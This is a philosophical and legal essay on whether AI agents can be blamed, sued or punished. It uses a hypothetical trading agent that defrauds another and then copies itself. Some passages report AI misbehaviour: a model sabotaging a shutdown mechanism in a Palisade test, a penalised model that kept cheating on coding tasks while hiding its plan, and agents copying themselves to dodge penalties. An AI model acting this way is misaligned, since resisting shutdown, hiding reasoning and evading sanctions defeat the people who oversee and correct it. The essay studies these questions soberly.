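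A better argument concerns a zombie that has harmed someone. It can explain why it acted and why the act was wrong, and it offers to compensate the victim. Semler asks why the zombie should be excused just because it doesn't know how harm feels. Véliz would say that it has only learned the words, but she would then have to explain what it fails to understand besides the feeling itself. Chalmers's Vulcans, who are conscious but feel neither pleasure nor pain, raise another problem. Véliz's view presumably has the awkward result that a Vulcan who spent her life running an honest hospital would not be a moral agent.

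If the victim, B, is also a machine and feels nothing, A doesn't need to know what pain is like to understand what it did. It does need to understand deception, ownership and perhaps what it is to have one's plans ruined. A's lack of feeling would matter more if B could suffer, since A would then not understand part of what made the act wrong.

### The psychopath's excuse

Psychopaths are the nearest human example of knowing moral rules without caring about them. They can discuss right and wrong and may be highly intelligent, but they show little guilt or sympathy. Véliz follows the philosopher Neil Levy, who argues that psychopaths aren't fully responsible, because they don't respond to moral reasons as moral reasons and didn't make themselves that way. If that excuses a human being, it should also excuse an unfeeling machine that can only recite the rules.

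Researchers disagree about how well psychopaths understand moral rules. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported that psychopaths in British secure hospitals had trouble distinguishing moral rules from conventions. An American study in 2012 used a different method and found that, overall, prisoners who were more psychopathic did no worse than others. If Blair was right, psychopaths lack some understanding as well as feeling, so they tell us less about a machine that has understanding without feeling.

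Semler offers two other explanations. Psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, as most of their victims would say. Or they may lack moral agency because they are poor at governing themselves, which is a matter of reasoning rather than sympathy. Véliz claims that sentience is necessary for moral agency and allows that moral emotions may be necessary too. She doesn't deny that psychopaths are sentient.

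The comparison with psychopaths also misleads, because we picture a psychopath as someone who ignores other people's interests to pursue his own, and a machine without feelings might have no interests of its own. Semler suggests that such an agent could have more desires about others than about itself, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying selfish desires. It could keep all its promises even if it were incapable of feeling bad about breaking them.

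A's conduct was much closer to the psychopath's, and one kind of blame may fit both. Philosophers distinguish attributability, which concerns what an act shows about the agent, from accountability, which concerns what others can demand of the agent. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue that the behaviour of some AI systems can express the quality of their will, and that the systems can be blameworthy for it in the attributability sense. They draw on the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who ties praise and blame to good and ill will. Véliz also relies on Arpaly, but concludes that machines can't have ill will because they don't feel. They disagree about whether a desire has to involve a feeling. If it doesn't, A may really be greedy and dishonest, in roughly the way a psychopath may be cruel, though this leaves open whether B can demand anything of it.

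### Resentment

In his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson approached responsibility through the feelings people have about how others treat them. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you would resent him only for the contempt. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and similar responses "reactive attitudes". Victims resent a wrong, bystanders feel indignant about it, and wrongdoers may feel guilty.

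We drop attitudes such as resentment for two kinds of reason. The first kind, such as "He didn't see your hand", excuses a single act, though we could still resent the man for another act tomorrow. The second kind, such as "He's only two", exempts a person from resentment more generally. In that case we take what Strawson called the objective attitude and treat the person as someone to manage, train or cure.

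Almost everyone takes the objective attitude to A. Its firm might retrain it, and the exchange might restrict it. If A is responsible only when resentment towards it makes sense, the next question is whether facts about A must first justify that resentment, or whether our practice of holding others responsible is more basic. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, draws on accounts of responsibility that give our practices a large role, and argues that we could hold AI systems responsible in some ways. But practice can't settle everything, since many people get angry at printers and usually accept afterwards that the printer meant them no harm. Semler admits that the argument for unconscious moral agents won't convince those who base responsibility on emotions.

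Strawson doubted that people could ever give up resentment, but machines might never develop it. If B learned of the fraud and simply lowered its estimate of A's reliability, it would be predicting A's behaviour without resenting it. In Grok's town, Anchor's quarrel with Flora over the stolen credits looked more like resentment, but a model's angry words are no better evidence of feeling than its complaints of pain.

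### Jarvis and the fertiliser

Psychologists and philosophers have tested whether people blame machines. For *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Stuart and Kneer recruited 614 people in the United States online and kept the 513 who passed their checks. Each participant read one of twelve versions of a story in which Jarvis spreads a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater, with about 43 readers per version. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot that "can take his own decisions". Jarvis either knew about the pollution or didn't, and either a dry season made many people ill or heavy rain prevented any harm.

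Participants rated how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved, on scales from one to seven. Whether he knew mattered most. Setting the other factors aside, knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame, and the type of agent for about 4%. The type of agent made no significant overall difference to how wrong participants thought the action was. They also credited the robot with about as much knowledge as the other agents, and didn't switch to saying that it merely "had information" when the researchers offered them that option.

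When people did fall ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They also blamed it less than a robot whose pollution had harmed nobody, which Stuart and Kneer call an "inverse outcome effect". The researchers suggest that after a real disaster people look past the robot for a human who is responsible for it. That is plausible, but the effect is only weak evidence for it so far. The difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not significant when it didn't. Participants could rate only Jarvis, so we can't see whether they shifted the blame to his employer.

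These answers show how readily people apply the language of blame to a robot in a short story, but as Stuart and Kneer point out, that doesn't mean the robot deserves it. The victims were also all human, and someone who blames a robot for poisoning a village might feel nothing when agent A empties agent B's account.

### Get off my foot

In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), the American philosopher Stephen Darwall also starts with one person standing on another's foot. If you are standing on mine, I can try to get you to move in two ways. I can point out that I am in pain, a bad thing that anyone nearby has a reason to stop. Or I can demand that you get off because it is my foot. In making that demand, I address you in particular, and I assume that I have the authority to make it and that you can recognise that authority and act on it. I also treat you as someone who could hold yourself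 to the demand and make similar demands of me.

Véliz also uses the example of someone standing on another's foot. If a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, Véliz doubts that a zombie that has never felt pain would really be responding to her reason when it moved. Darwall's second way of asking might avoid this problem. The zombie could move because the woman had the right to decide who stood on her foot, and it wouldn't need to know how a crushed toe feels. But it would need to accept her authority, because if it moved only to avoid being hit, it would be responding to a threat.

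A similar question arises whenever two trading agents, A and B, deal with each other. If A promises B a delivery by six, it appears to give B the authority to demand that delivery. But that authority may belong entirely to B's firm, just as an ambassador who delivers a protest speaks with her government's authority and loses it if she is recalled. To hold A to account in Darwall's sense, B would need some authority of its own, and A would have to be able to recognise that authority.

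### Who may blame A?

A person can deserve blame even when the one blaming them lacks the standing to do so. A man who cheats at cards is badly placed to complain when someone cheats him, even if the complaint is true. People can also lack standing because they helped cause the wrong, or because it is none of their business.

B's firm has the clearest standing to blame A because it lost the credits, provided it doesn't send out false warnings itself. A's firm has much less. If it rewarded A for every profitable trade and never asked how A made the money, its indignation about A's dishonesty would be hard to take seriously. Other traders on the exchange are bystanders, but they rely on honest warnings, so A's lie is partly their business. They can be indignant and refuse to deal with A, but they can't forgive it for what it did to B's firm.

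B's own standing to blame A is doubtful even if B is a moral patient. Suppose A and B run on the same model, and B would have sent the same message if it had been working for A's firm. A human victim can seldom be sure what he would have done in the thief's place, but B's firm could test this in an afternoon, and the result might make B's blame look hypocritical. But B didn't cheat anyone. Many people have never stolen partly because they were never tempted, and they can still complain when someone robs them.

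Suppose B writes to A, "Your warning was false. Return the credits." B has no memory of the fraud, so it must have learned of the fraud from the exchange's records. That needn't weaken its complaint, just as it wouldn't weaken the complaint of someone who was drugged and robbed and learned of the robbery from the police.

The same two sentences could also be an error report. An error report is meant for whoever can fix the fault, and the matter is closed once the fault is gone. A complaint is addressed to the wrongdoer and concerns what they owed the victim. If your neighbour breaks a promise, giving him a better calendar may prevent the next broken promise, but he still owes you an apology for this one.

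We could look for the difference in how B behaves. B should treat A's lie differently from a glitch that cost it just as much, and it should drop the accusation if it learns that the exchange had told A about a freeze. It should accept that A could make the same complaint against it. An apology or the return of the credits should matter to B even after A can no longer cheat it. If B's firm could end the complaint by editing one line of B's instructions, the complaint was probably the firm's.

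None of this would prove that B felt wronged, but it would at least give A something it could answer. If A's firm had retrained A overnight, A might reply that it had never sent the message.

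## Which entity would answer for the offence in law?

To sue over the lost credits, B's firm has to name a defendant. Suppose A defrauds B of ninety credits. A minute later, A makes three copies of itself, each with a full memory of the fraud, and the original process then ends. A1 keeps A's account on the exchange, with the credits in it. A2 moves to a hosting company in another country. A3 gets new instructions and starts work for a different firm, which knows nothing about the fraud.

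### Three copies of a thief

The model is easy to identify, but thousands of other agents run on it, and B may be one of them. A court that restricted the model because of A's fraud could therefore punish B, the victim. A's actions also depended on its instructions and its memory of earlier tricks, not only on the model's weights.

A complicated agent may run on more than one model. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant asked to speed up a slow internet connection. It starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and deploys several small open-source ones. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of the small models has used a defence contractor's network. By then the small models are gone, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection to that network.

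An instance is at least the thing that acted, but the instance that lied to B has ended, and its three successors all remember lying. On Parfit's view, each has as good a claim as the others to be A. If all three owe the debt, a court can still stop B's firm from collecting it three times, but A3's new firm may lose the use of an agent over something that happened before the firm was involved. If none of them owes anything, any agent can escape its debts by copying itself and shutting down the original.

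The account on the exchange outlasts any instance and holds the credits, so B's firm can find it and a court can freeze it. This would work well against A1. But A's firm could put an honest agent in charge of the account, while A2 opens a new account abroad and starts again. A character, with a recognisable name and manner, can survive even a change of model, but all three copies share the same character, and a good imitation would have it too. The constitution of Emergence AI's towns kept an agent answerable after it split into copies, but that still leaves open which copy should be held to account.

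The owner, A's firm, has a registered address and probably some money, so B's firm would normally sue it first. But owners can be abroad, bankrupt, dead or impossible to find. Even a solvent owner can prevent only what it can foresee and watch for, and firms use agents partly so that they don't have to watch every step. Arbel and colleagues compare holding only the owner liable to a legal system in which only Wal-Mart could be liable if one of its employees went on a murderous rampage.

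They therefore separate two tasks. "Thin" identification connects each act to a human who stands behind the machine. "Thick" identification sorts the machines themselves into lasting units with stable goals, so that a sanction reaches whatever was pursuing the goal. They illustrate the second task with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't stop Betty. Suppose instead that each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her savings before a court can seize them, so the law has to punish both.

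If A's copies all want the firm to have more credits, a penalty on A2 leaves A1 free to carry on for all of them. If each copy wants to be the one that gets the credits, they are rivals.

There is a little evidence about how models regard their copies. In 2025 Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, resistance rose among the models that had already resisted. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But the warning may only have made the shutdown sound more dramatic, and the models may have been imitating the many stories in their training data about machines that don't want to die.

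### A company run by machines

Arbel and colleagues propose giving the law a company to deal with, so that it needn't look for the right instance. Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is a legal person that people own and AI agents run. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Identifiable people set up the A-corp and give it some property. A public registry records who they are, gives the A-corp a unique number and stores the public half of its cryptographic keys.
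2. The owners give the secret half to an AI manager. Whoever holds this key can spend the A-corp's money, make contracts in its name and settle its lawsuits.
3. The manager issues limited passes, or tokens, to other agents. One token might allow purchases of up to $100, while another might only let its holder look at network settings.
4. Before dealing with an agent, the other side checks its token against the registry. If the agent has no authority for the deal, the check fails, much as a card payment fails above the card's limit.
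5. If something goes wrong, investigators follow the signatures from the token back to the main key, and from there to the A-corp and its owners. The victim sues the A-corp, which pays out of its own property.

If A's three copies all held tokens from one A-corp, it would no longer matter which copy did what, and the A-corp would owe B's firm the ninety credits. It couldn't plead that a rogue copy had exceeded its authority, because the law would recognise no separate agent inside it. The owners would normally lose only what they had invested, but courts could take their personal assets if the owners had underfunded the A-corp, mixed its funds with their own or used it to hide a fraud. The owners would also remain liable for their own negligence.

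For thick identification, Arbel and colleagues rely on the agents' need for money and computing power, which almost any goal requires. A manager has good reason not to share the main key with an agent that has different goals. Suppose one copy has to book a flight to Istanbul and another has to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the key, it might let the other compare taxi fares but not buy tickets. If a manager trusts the wrong agents, they will spend the A-corp's money and bankrupt it. The A-corps that survive should increasingly behave like single agents with consistent goals. This could take a while, and in the meantime B's firm might be dealing with an A-corp that is heading for bankruptcy.

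A harder problem in the case of A and B is that A could send its warning unsigned and collect the credits at an address outside the registry. Under the proposal, an agent that acts without the certificate has not acted for its A-corp. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require agents to register before they do anything significant in public, and require businesses to check agents' credentials or face penalties, perhaps including shared liability. Under those rules, B should have ignored the warning. The rules would give firms a reason to build less gullible agents, but they might also leave B's firm with part of the loss.

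Arbel and colleagues argue that legal penalties can influence a machine even if it has no desires or fears, which are what make fines work on people. They use "want" and "goal" only to describe behaviour, which is their reply to the objection that this treats machines too much like people. An agent, in their sense, acts in complex ways that tend to bring about particular results. If breaking the law deprives it of the resources it needs for those results, a competent agent will tend to obey. They mention in a note that even bacteria change course when the nutrients around them change.

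This answers the objection about feelings. But a bacterium encounters its sugar directly, whereas A would have to work out that a message it is about to send might lead a court to take its credits months later. Whether agents do this reliably depends on the agents, not on how we define "goal".

### Agents without owners

A-corps always have human owners, so they are least useful for an agent that has none. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner's death. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody to sue, especially if volunteers around the world contributed to its code.

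Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind find a model in maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner hides behind a chain of companies in another country, so a court can arrest the ship and treat it as the defendant. If nobody defends it and pays the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo. Nobody has to believe that the ship is conscious. In the same way, a court could seize an ownerless agent's funds or "arrest" its software.

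On one view, personhood is a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities confer for practical reasons, and the bundle can differ between beings. An agent could be subject to sanctions without having a vote, or make contracts without anyone deciding whether it is conscious. But it would need an address, meaning a stable way to identify it, communicate with it and make it bear the consequences of its actions. Registration with a trusted authority or a cryptographic identity could provide one.

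The comparison with ships works less well for something that can copy itself. A ship can be in only one place at a time, and other shipowners will pay good money for it. If a court arrested A2's software, A1 and A3 would keep running, and nobody would bid much at auction for weights that anyone can download. A2's funds would be a better target. An agent could also easily abandon its cryptographic identity, although it might hesitate if that meant losing its money and reputation.

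Arbel and colleagues would instead make it hard for agents without an A-corp to operate. Companies that sell computing power would have reason to prefer customers they can sue, and an agent that can't buy computing power can't run. That might stop an ownerless agent, but it wouldn't compensate anyone the agent had already harmed. A legal system could both require registration and arrest the funds of any agent that avoided it.

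Leibo and colleagues also discuss personhood as a form of protection. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, recognising it as an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have a duty to look after it. An agent's bundle could include duties others owe it, as the river's does, without including the ship's liabilities. B could therefore have legal protection even if A could never be a defendant.

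### Hallevy's three models

Criminal law generally requires a guilty mind as well as a forbidden act, so finding the right entity is only the start. The Israeli legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy set out three models of criminal liability for AI in 2010 and developed them in *When Robots Kill* (2013):

- Perpetration through another: the machine is an innocent instrument, like a small child whom an adult sends to steal. The offender is the programmer or user who had the criminal intent.
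- Natural and probable consequence: nobody intended this crime, but a programmer or user should have foreseen that the machine would probably commit it. That person can be liable for negligence. If they were planning a different crime, they can be liable for this one much as an accomplice might be.
- Direct liability: the machine performs the act and has whatever state of mind the offence requires, so the machine is itself guilty, possibly alongside one or more people.

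If A's firm built A to swindle, the first model fits. If the firm merely rewarded profit and should have expected some cheating, the second fits better. However, fraud usually requires dishonesty, so carelessness alone would not normally make anyone guilty of it. If nobody could have foreseen the false warning, there is an offender only under the third model.

The third model is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because Hallevy's reading of the mental requirements doesn't involve feelings. Roughly, knowledge means taking in facts and processing them, and intention means having a purpose. A had the relevant facts, and its purpose was to get B's credits. Whether A would also be morally blameworthy is a separate question. But the model depends on our being able to identify the machine that did it, so it gives us no way to decide which of the three copies to put on trial.

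### Are machines like companies?

Hallevy defends direct liability by comparing machines to companies. Courts convict companies, which are abstractions, so he thinks it would be unreasonable to refuse to convict AI systems, which simulate human attributes much better than companies do. In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) find similar comparisons in several other writers and argue that these comparisons don't help.

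Bhargava and Velasquez's main objection is that a company consists of people and acts through them, whereas an AI agent does neither. If everyone at a racist company gives up their racist beliefs, the company will change too. But if a racist programmer writes software that approves mortgages and later repents, the software will go on discriminating. One usual reason for punishing companies is that a fine gives shareholders an incentive to control the management, but this doesn't apply to an AI agent, which has no shareholders inside it. A company's fine also affects people, whereas nobody would feel it if we punished a self-driving car by giving it a virus. Bhargava and Velasquez compare this to shooting arrows at the sky because of a tornado.

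They also argue that companies nearly always have an excuse that machines lack. A company can do only what its members make it do, so it is like someone whose brain an evil neuroscientist controls. A machine can act without a person directing each step. There may therefore be a stronger case for holding machines responsible than for holding companies responsible. If so, it is a mistake to base the case for machines on the case for companies.

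These objections concern moral responsibility. Bhargava and Velasquez accept that corporate personhood might be a sufficient legal precedent for making robots legal persons, and a prosecutor relying on Hallevy would need little more from the comparison. Their claim that AI agents are not made up of other agents is also out of date, since it is untrue of the home assistant with its seventeen copies. An A-corp largely avoids the main objection because its human owners would feel a fine. But punishing an A-corp is simply punishing a company, so it doesn't vindicate Hallevy's comparison either.

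### Could B sue A?

If A and B each worked through an A-corp, B's A-corp could sue A's in its own name for the credits. But the owners of B's A-corp could pay the damages out to themselves and close it down.

Two of the three people who proposed A-corps, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, had already gone further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argued that advanced AIs should themselves have the basic rights of private law, which are to make contracts, own property and bring claims against those who damage it. Their aim was to protect people. If an AI's goals conflict with ours, we can switch it off or retrain it, and it has no lawful way to achieve them, so each side does better by attacking first, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides end up worse off than if neither had attacked.

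Trade could change this. If we and an AI both expect to profit from thousands of small deals with each other, whichever side attacks loses its future profits. But the AI has little reason to trade if we can take its goods and refuse to pay, so it needs courts that will enforce its contracts and protect its property.

The argument requires only claims between humans and AIs, but it would be odd to stop there, because property isn't worth much to an AI if another AI can freely take it. An AI with these rights could presumably sue another AI, and a court could make the loser pay out of its own property. B could sue over the credits only if it owned them. If it was trading for its firm, the credits would belong to the firm, and B could sue only over something of its own, such as wages it had saved. B would still have to decide which of A's copies to sue.

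Creating such claimants carries risks. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) warns that a powerful AI could use property and contracts to accumulate wealth at everyone else's expense, although a sufficiently powerful one might do so without legal rights. It adds that one company could create vast numbers of digital persons, which would be a serious problem if they could vote. Both risks are reasons to specify which rights B gets, but neither is a strong reason to stop it from recovering ninety credits.

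### Who pays in late 2026?

At present, if one firm's agent damages another's, a person or a company has to pay. According to AI Frontiers, American law doesn't recognise AI systems as legal persons and hasn't settled whether they are products, services, platforms or something else. The firm whose agent was damaged therefore has to find a person or company to sue and a legal ground for doing so.

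The simplest ground for liability is a contract. If the exchange's terms make each member responsible for its agent, A's firm will probably have to pay, even if no one there was at fault.

Without such terms, the claim depends on the kind of loss. If A's firm still holds the credits, B's firm has a good chance of getting them back even if A's firm was innocent, because nobody should keep the proceeds of a fraud. Compensation for the lost hour of trading is harder to get. B's firm could argue that A's firm was negligent in choosing or supervising its agent, but English and American courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses between strangers. The rule that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs might help, but A isn't an employee in law, so a court would have to extend the rule by analogy.

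B's firm could also sue for deceit. A lie to B can count as a lie to its firm, but a person must have been dishonest, because the law doesn't count A's state of mind. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency platform, software on both sides made trades at about 250 times the market rate, and the platform reversed them. The platform argued that the trader had known the prices were a mistake. The majority considered what the trader's programmer had known, found that he was unaware of any such mistake, and held that the platform had broken its contract. On the same reasoning, if nobody at A's firm knew that A might send false warnings, a claim for deceit would probably fail.

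Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they were not careless or that the harm was not foreseeable.

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to look into a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would make the robots themselves responsible for repairing the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the Commission never proposed such a status. In 2020 Parliament said that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The Commission instead proposed in 2022 to make it easier for victims to prove fault in cases involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

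The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates only human beings, and it excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes. A consumer might have a claim if a defective agent destroyed their files, but B's firm would not.

### States that rule it out

Four American states now bar AI systems from legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, with a law that also covers animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota's ban became law in April 2023, as Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) reported, and Utah's followed in 2024. Tennessee was the fourth, with a bill that, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), excludes AI from the legal definitions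 of "human being", "life" and "natural person", and passed the Senate by 26 votes to 6 and the House by 93 to 2.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) listed Tennessee's bill as pending at the end of June. But AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor had signed it, and on 1 September AI Frontiers counted it among the four enacted laws. Legislators have introduced similar bills in twelve states since 2022. Oklahoma's bill passed the state House 94 to 2 in March 2026, but AI Frontiers did not include it among the four.

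Such a law makes little immediate difference to A as an offender. Its main effect is to stop a judge from treating A as a person later. Some sponsors want to stop companies from avoiding liability by blaming their machines. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* replies that the law can already hold several parties responsible for one harm, and that banning AI liability doesn't make companies more accountable. B's firm loses nothing by the ban if A's firm can pay.

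If A2 has no owner, the ban could matter more, since it would rule out making A2 a defendant by treating it as a legal person. A court might still be able to take the money. American courts already hear forfeiture cases against sums of cash without treating the cash as a legal person.

A-corps might also survive the bans. AI Frontiers notes that the bans don't address whether non-persons can run corporations, and the legal person in an A-corp is the company. Arbel and colleagues cite as a precedent a Tennessee statute that recognises organisations that govern themselves by algorithm. Newer bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin would leave less room for A-corps, because they would bar an AI from owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for harm.

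If B turned out to have interests of its own, the bans would matter a great deal when it was the victim. It couldn't own the credits or sue for them, and nobody could sue on its behalf in the way Feinberg thought a lawyer could for a cheated dog. A state could still protect B without making it a person. Idaho denies personhood to dogs too, but cruelty to them is a crime there. A similar law for machines would let a prosecutor charge anyone who tortured B, although B would have no claim to compensation and no say in whether to settle.

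The newer bills would make even that protection harder to justify, because they declare AI systems non-sentient. A legislature that had passed such a bill would have to contradict its own declaration before it could outlaw cruelty to machines. If a single firm owned both agents and directed A to attack B, and B could suffer, only B would have a complaint, and no court in Idaho could hear it.

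## What would punishment do to a machine?

If the exchange proved that A sent the false warning and had access to A's account and software, it could take credits from the account, order A's firm to retrain A, suspend A for a month or delete it. Comparable treatment would punish a human trader. Whether these measures would punish A, or do any good, depends partly on what punishment is for.

People usually give five justifications for punishment: the wrongdoer deserves to suffer (retribution), the threat of it discourages offences (deterrence), it can improve the wrongdoer (reform), it can prevent further offences while it lasts (incapacitation), and it can declare publicly that the act was wrong (condemnation). These purposes require different things of the offender, so punishing a machine could serve some of them very well and others not at all.

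### Friction in the gears

Retribution is the hardest purpose of punishment to apply to a machine. In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) considers an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that it would be unfair to hold the programmers responsible for a decision they couldn't predict, or the commanding officer for one he didn't control, which leaves the machine as the remaining candidate.

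Sparrow suggests that we could dock a machine's wages, if it earned any, restrain it, send electric shocks through the sensors with which it detects damage, or destroy it. But he denies that any of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that we found morally compelling. If a grieving relative asked whether the machine had suffered enough, it would not be adequate to answer that its gears need oil or that it hasn't been able to play chess online. Sparrow's test is whether, if we later found out that the machine was innocent, we would feel that we had done it a serious wrong and owed it compensation.

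A fine on A fails this test. If the exchange fined A fifty credits and then discovered that another agent had sent the message, it would owe A's firm a refund, but few people would think it owed A anything.

Sparrow acknowledges assuming that punishment requires suffering. Chalmers's Vulcans, who never feel pain or distress, are a reason to doubt this. If a Vulcan murderer spent twenty years in prison and lost her life's research, we would probably say that prison had punished her, because it took away something she cared about. Retribution may therefore require only that the offender has interests. A still isn't a good candidate for it, since its interest in credits looks like an instruction from its firm.

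If no machine can deserve punishment, people may want retribution that nobody can properly provide. The philosopher John Danaher called this the "retribution gap" in 2016. He argued that people look for a culpable wrongdoer when something terrible happens, but that there may not be one when a robot causes the harm. One danger is that they will scapegoat someone, such as a programmer who took every reasonable precaution. Danaher also saw an opportunity, because more such cases might lead people to reconsider whether retribution is a good reason to punish anyone.

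The gap is probably narrower when one machine injures another. B's firm mostly wants its credits back, and B has no grieving relatives. But if B had been managing a pension fund, the pensioners might well want somebody to suffer for the fraud, even though A lied only to B.

### Fining a thief who has twenty credits

To be deterred, A has to foresee the penalty, have something to lose and be able to act differently. It doesn't have to suffer or deserve anything. Arbel and colleagues think that penalties can influence agents without feelings, and have put a simulation online in which readers can change the legal incentives and watch language models respond. The simulation is more a demonstration than a test of how agents behave when they think nobody is watching.

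Even an agent that responds perfectly to penalties may be impossible to deter with fines. Suppose A can steal 10 credits and the exchange detects one theft in five. A penalty of F credits costs A an average of F/5 per theft, which exceeds the gain of 10 only if F is above 50. If the exchange also makes A return the 10 stolen credits, they count towards the 50, so the fine on top must be above 40.

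Now suppose A has only 20 credits. After the theft it has 30, and the exchange can't take more than that. Losing 30 credits one time in five costs A an average of 6, so each theft still brings an expected profit of 4. That profit would be the same even if the exchange set the fine at a million credits. Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay "judgment-proof".

The exchange could get round this by detecting more thefts, since a penalty of 30 is enough if it catches more than one in three. Or it could require every agent to deposit 50 credits before trading, though this would also shut out honest agents that can't afford the deposit. It could also ban offenders permanently. If A expects to earn 60 credits from future trading, a ban costs it those 60 credits, or an average of 12 per theft, which is more than it gains. A ban can therefore deter an agent with no savings. But it won't deter an instance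 due to shut down in an hour, unless that instance takes into account what its firm or its copies will earn afterwards.

### Ten copies

Copying makes deterrence harder. Suppose A divides its 20 credits among ten copies, and each copy steals 10. The exchange catches two of them on average and takes everything they have, which is 12 credits each. The group has stolen 100 credits and lost 24, so it is 76 ahead. It would lose less if each thief immediately passed the stolen credits to a copy that never steals.

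The exchange could treat the copies as a single offender. If it catches any of them, it takes everything from all of them. The chance that all ten escape is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so the group has an 89% chance of losing its entire 120 credits. Its expected loss is 107 credits, more than the 100 the group stole.

| Copies that steal | Expected profit if the exchange takes only the culprit's credits | Expected profit if it takes every copy's credits |
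|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 20 | 5.6 |
| 7 | 52 | −1.1 |
| 10 | 76 | −7.1 |

Collective confiscation makes large gangs unprofitable, but a group of two or three still makes a profit. The figures are also based on the assumption that catching one copy doesn't help to catch the others. In practice it probably would, because copies tend to use the same tricks, and once the exchange recognises one false warning it can search its records for similar ones.

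Collective confiscation is fair only if the copies are working together. Arbel and colleagues mention a paternity dispute in Brazil in which a DNA test couldn't tell which of two identical twins was the father and neither would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support. That may have been the best way to provide for the child, but one twin was paying for his brother's child. A copy of A that now works for an innocent firm would be in a similar position, and its employer would bear the loss.

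Deletion is an even weaker threat than a fine if an agent cares only that some copy of it survives. The exchange would have to threaten every copy, or threaten something the copies can't duplicate, such as money or a good reputation.

### Machine guilt

Reform seems much more promising, because engineers can change a machine more directly than a prison can change a prisoner. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay about future military robots, argues against Sparrow that robots could be fit subjects for punishment without being able to suffer. A robot that works among people will make mistakes, including moral ones, so it needs a way to learn from criticism. For this the essay proposes "machine guilt", a state in which the robot represents that it did something wrong and how serious it was, and as a result evaluates similar actions differently in future. Human guilt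 has the same effect, but machine guilt wouldn't have to be painful.

The essay concedes that treatment which doesn't harm the robot may not be punishment in the strict sense, and so calls it "punishment*". This means doing the same sort of thing to a robot that we do to people, such as disabling or destroying it, in a way that condemns what it did. Destroying a robot won't teach it anything, though others might learn from it. If we hurt human offenders only because they won't learn otherwise, it is an advantage that robots can learn without pain. We should be ashamed if we hurt them because we enjoy it, and losing that enjoyment is no reason not to punish* robots.

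But a retributivist is unlikely to accept either description. She thinks a murderer deserves to suffer even if he has already reformed, and even if she takes no pleasure in his suffering. The essay mentions that other philosophers have raised serious doubts about retributivism, but its own argument about robots doesn't refute the view.

The essay itself raises another difficulty. If engineers can build a robot that revises its values when punished, they could presumably build one that revises them when told it did wrong, which would make the punishment unnecessary. The Gradient leaves the choice open, saying that it depends on how closely we want to copy our treatment of people. Reform is therefore a reason to correct A, but not yet a reason to punish it.

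Correction may also fail. Arbel and colleagues compare training a model with rewards and penalties to scolding a puppy for urinating indoors. The puppy may learn only not to do it in the living room. Similarly, A might switch from sending warnings about frozen accounts to sending warnings about network faults. It might also learn to hide what it is doing. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI reported penalising a model when its written reasoning contained a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model often went on cheating but stopped writing down the plan.

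At least A's reform would be easier to check than a human prisoner's. A parole board has to guess how a prisoner will behave after release, whereas the exchange could rerun A's afternoon thousands of times and count the lies. The count would be misleading if A could tell it was being tested.

### Arresting a shopper

Incapacitation requires even less of the offender, which needn't learn or understand anything. We quarantine people with infectious diseases and chain up dangerous dogs to keep them from harming others, without blaming either.

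*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) describes a case in which Swiss police took a program into custody. The program, Random Darknet Shopper, was part of an art project. It had $100 in bitcoin to spend each week on an online marketplace, and its purchases went to a Swiss gallery for display. After it bought some Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, the police seized it and its purchases. They later returned everything except the Ecstasy.

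Seizing the program and its purchases would have incapacitated a machine that existed in only one place. If the artists had kept a copy, they could have used it to start buying again that evening. To incapacitate A, the exchange has to reach every copy that might do the same thing, or control something they all need. It can refuse to let any copy trade, including those in other countries that it can't delete.

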